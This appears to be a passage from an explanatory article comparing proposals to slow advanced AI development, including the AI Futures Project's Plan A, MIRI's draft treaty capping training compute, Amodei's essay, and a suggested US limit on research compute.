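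A critic of the announcement wanted to go further and punish researchers for spreading new methods, fearing that someone would otherwise publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the developers' safety claims. Another reader asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments had the algorithm. Each could run it secretly, so the deal would survive only if both were too afraid of misalignment to do so.

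Plan A also gets most of its progress from more computing power while holding methods back. If somebody found a much better method, there would be more chips to run it on. Another commenter therefore preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

### A stricter treaty

MIRI proposed a stricter limit in a draft treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, forbid training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and stop research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the permitted number of operations, so the treaty would have ruled out a model that was already months behind the leaders.

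MIRI's treaty restricts research, so it addresses algorithms that need less compute more directly than Plan A does. But research is harder to inspect than chips, because a researcher can develop an idea on paper. The treaty would also have to last until alignment was solved, and MIRI acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it. AI 2040 includes a similar option, Plan S, and the AI Futures Project conceded in its reply to its critic that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

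Delaying advanced AI also leaves people exposed for longer to diseases it might cure and to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Given these dangers, Alexander thinks a delay of decades is justified, but not one of centuries. He also expects Plan A to provide most of the benefits quickly, because expert-level AIs would still be at work. In the scenario, the economy can double every year. This argument is weaker for MIRI's treaty, under which no such AIs would exist, although Kokotajlo expects that over the next 20 years even today's AI would transform society about as much as the internet did.

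Agreements also tend to end. Treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander takes this as a reason to finish the alignment work within a decade or two rather than plan for a permanent pause.

### Political will

The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. The plan requires an American government willing to bind its own companies and a Chinese government willing to admit inspectors. Alexander thinks China could accept because it is behind, so an enforced tie would benefit it. The deal is harder to sell in Washington because the United States would give up its lead. Axios listed a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles. Kokotajlo said it was still good to recommend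 the right policy, even to an audience that would probably not listen.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposes much less. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Amodei's rule is that a democracy can slow down only by the length of its lead. By that rule, the United States could gain about seven months without China's cooperation, and any longer delay would require China to slow down too.

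Later that month the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, and the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both steps fall far short of a limit on training, but such a channel could help prevent the false alarms that make sabotage and Plan A's off switches dangerous.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He suggests, among other measures, requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. In Gan's model, racing laboratories use half of their computing power for research, so a 20% limit would constrain them. The American government could start enforcing the limit without Chinese consent, and would learn whether inspectors can tell research from ordinary use before a treaty depended on their ability to do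 so.
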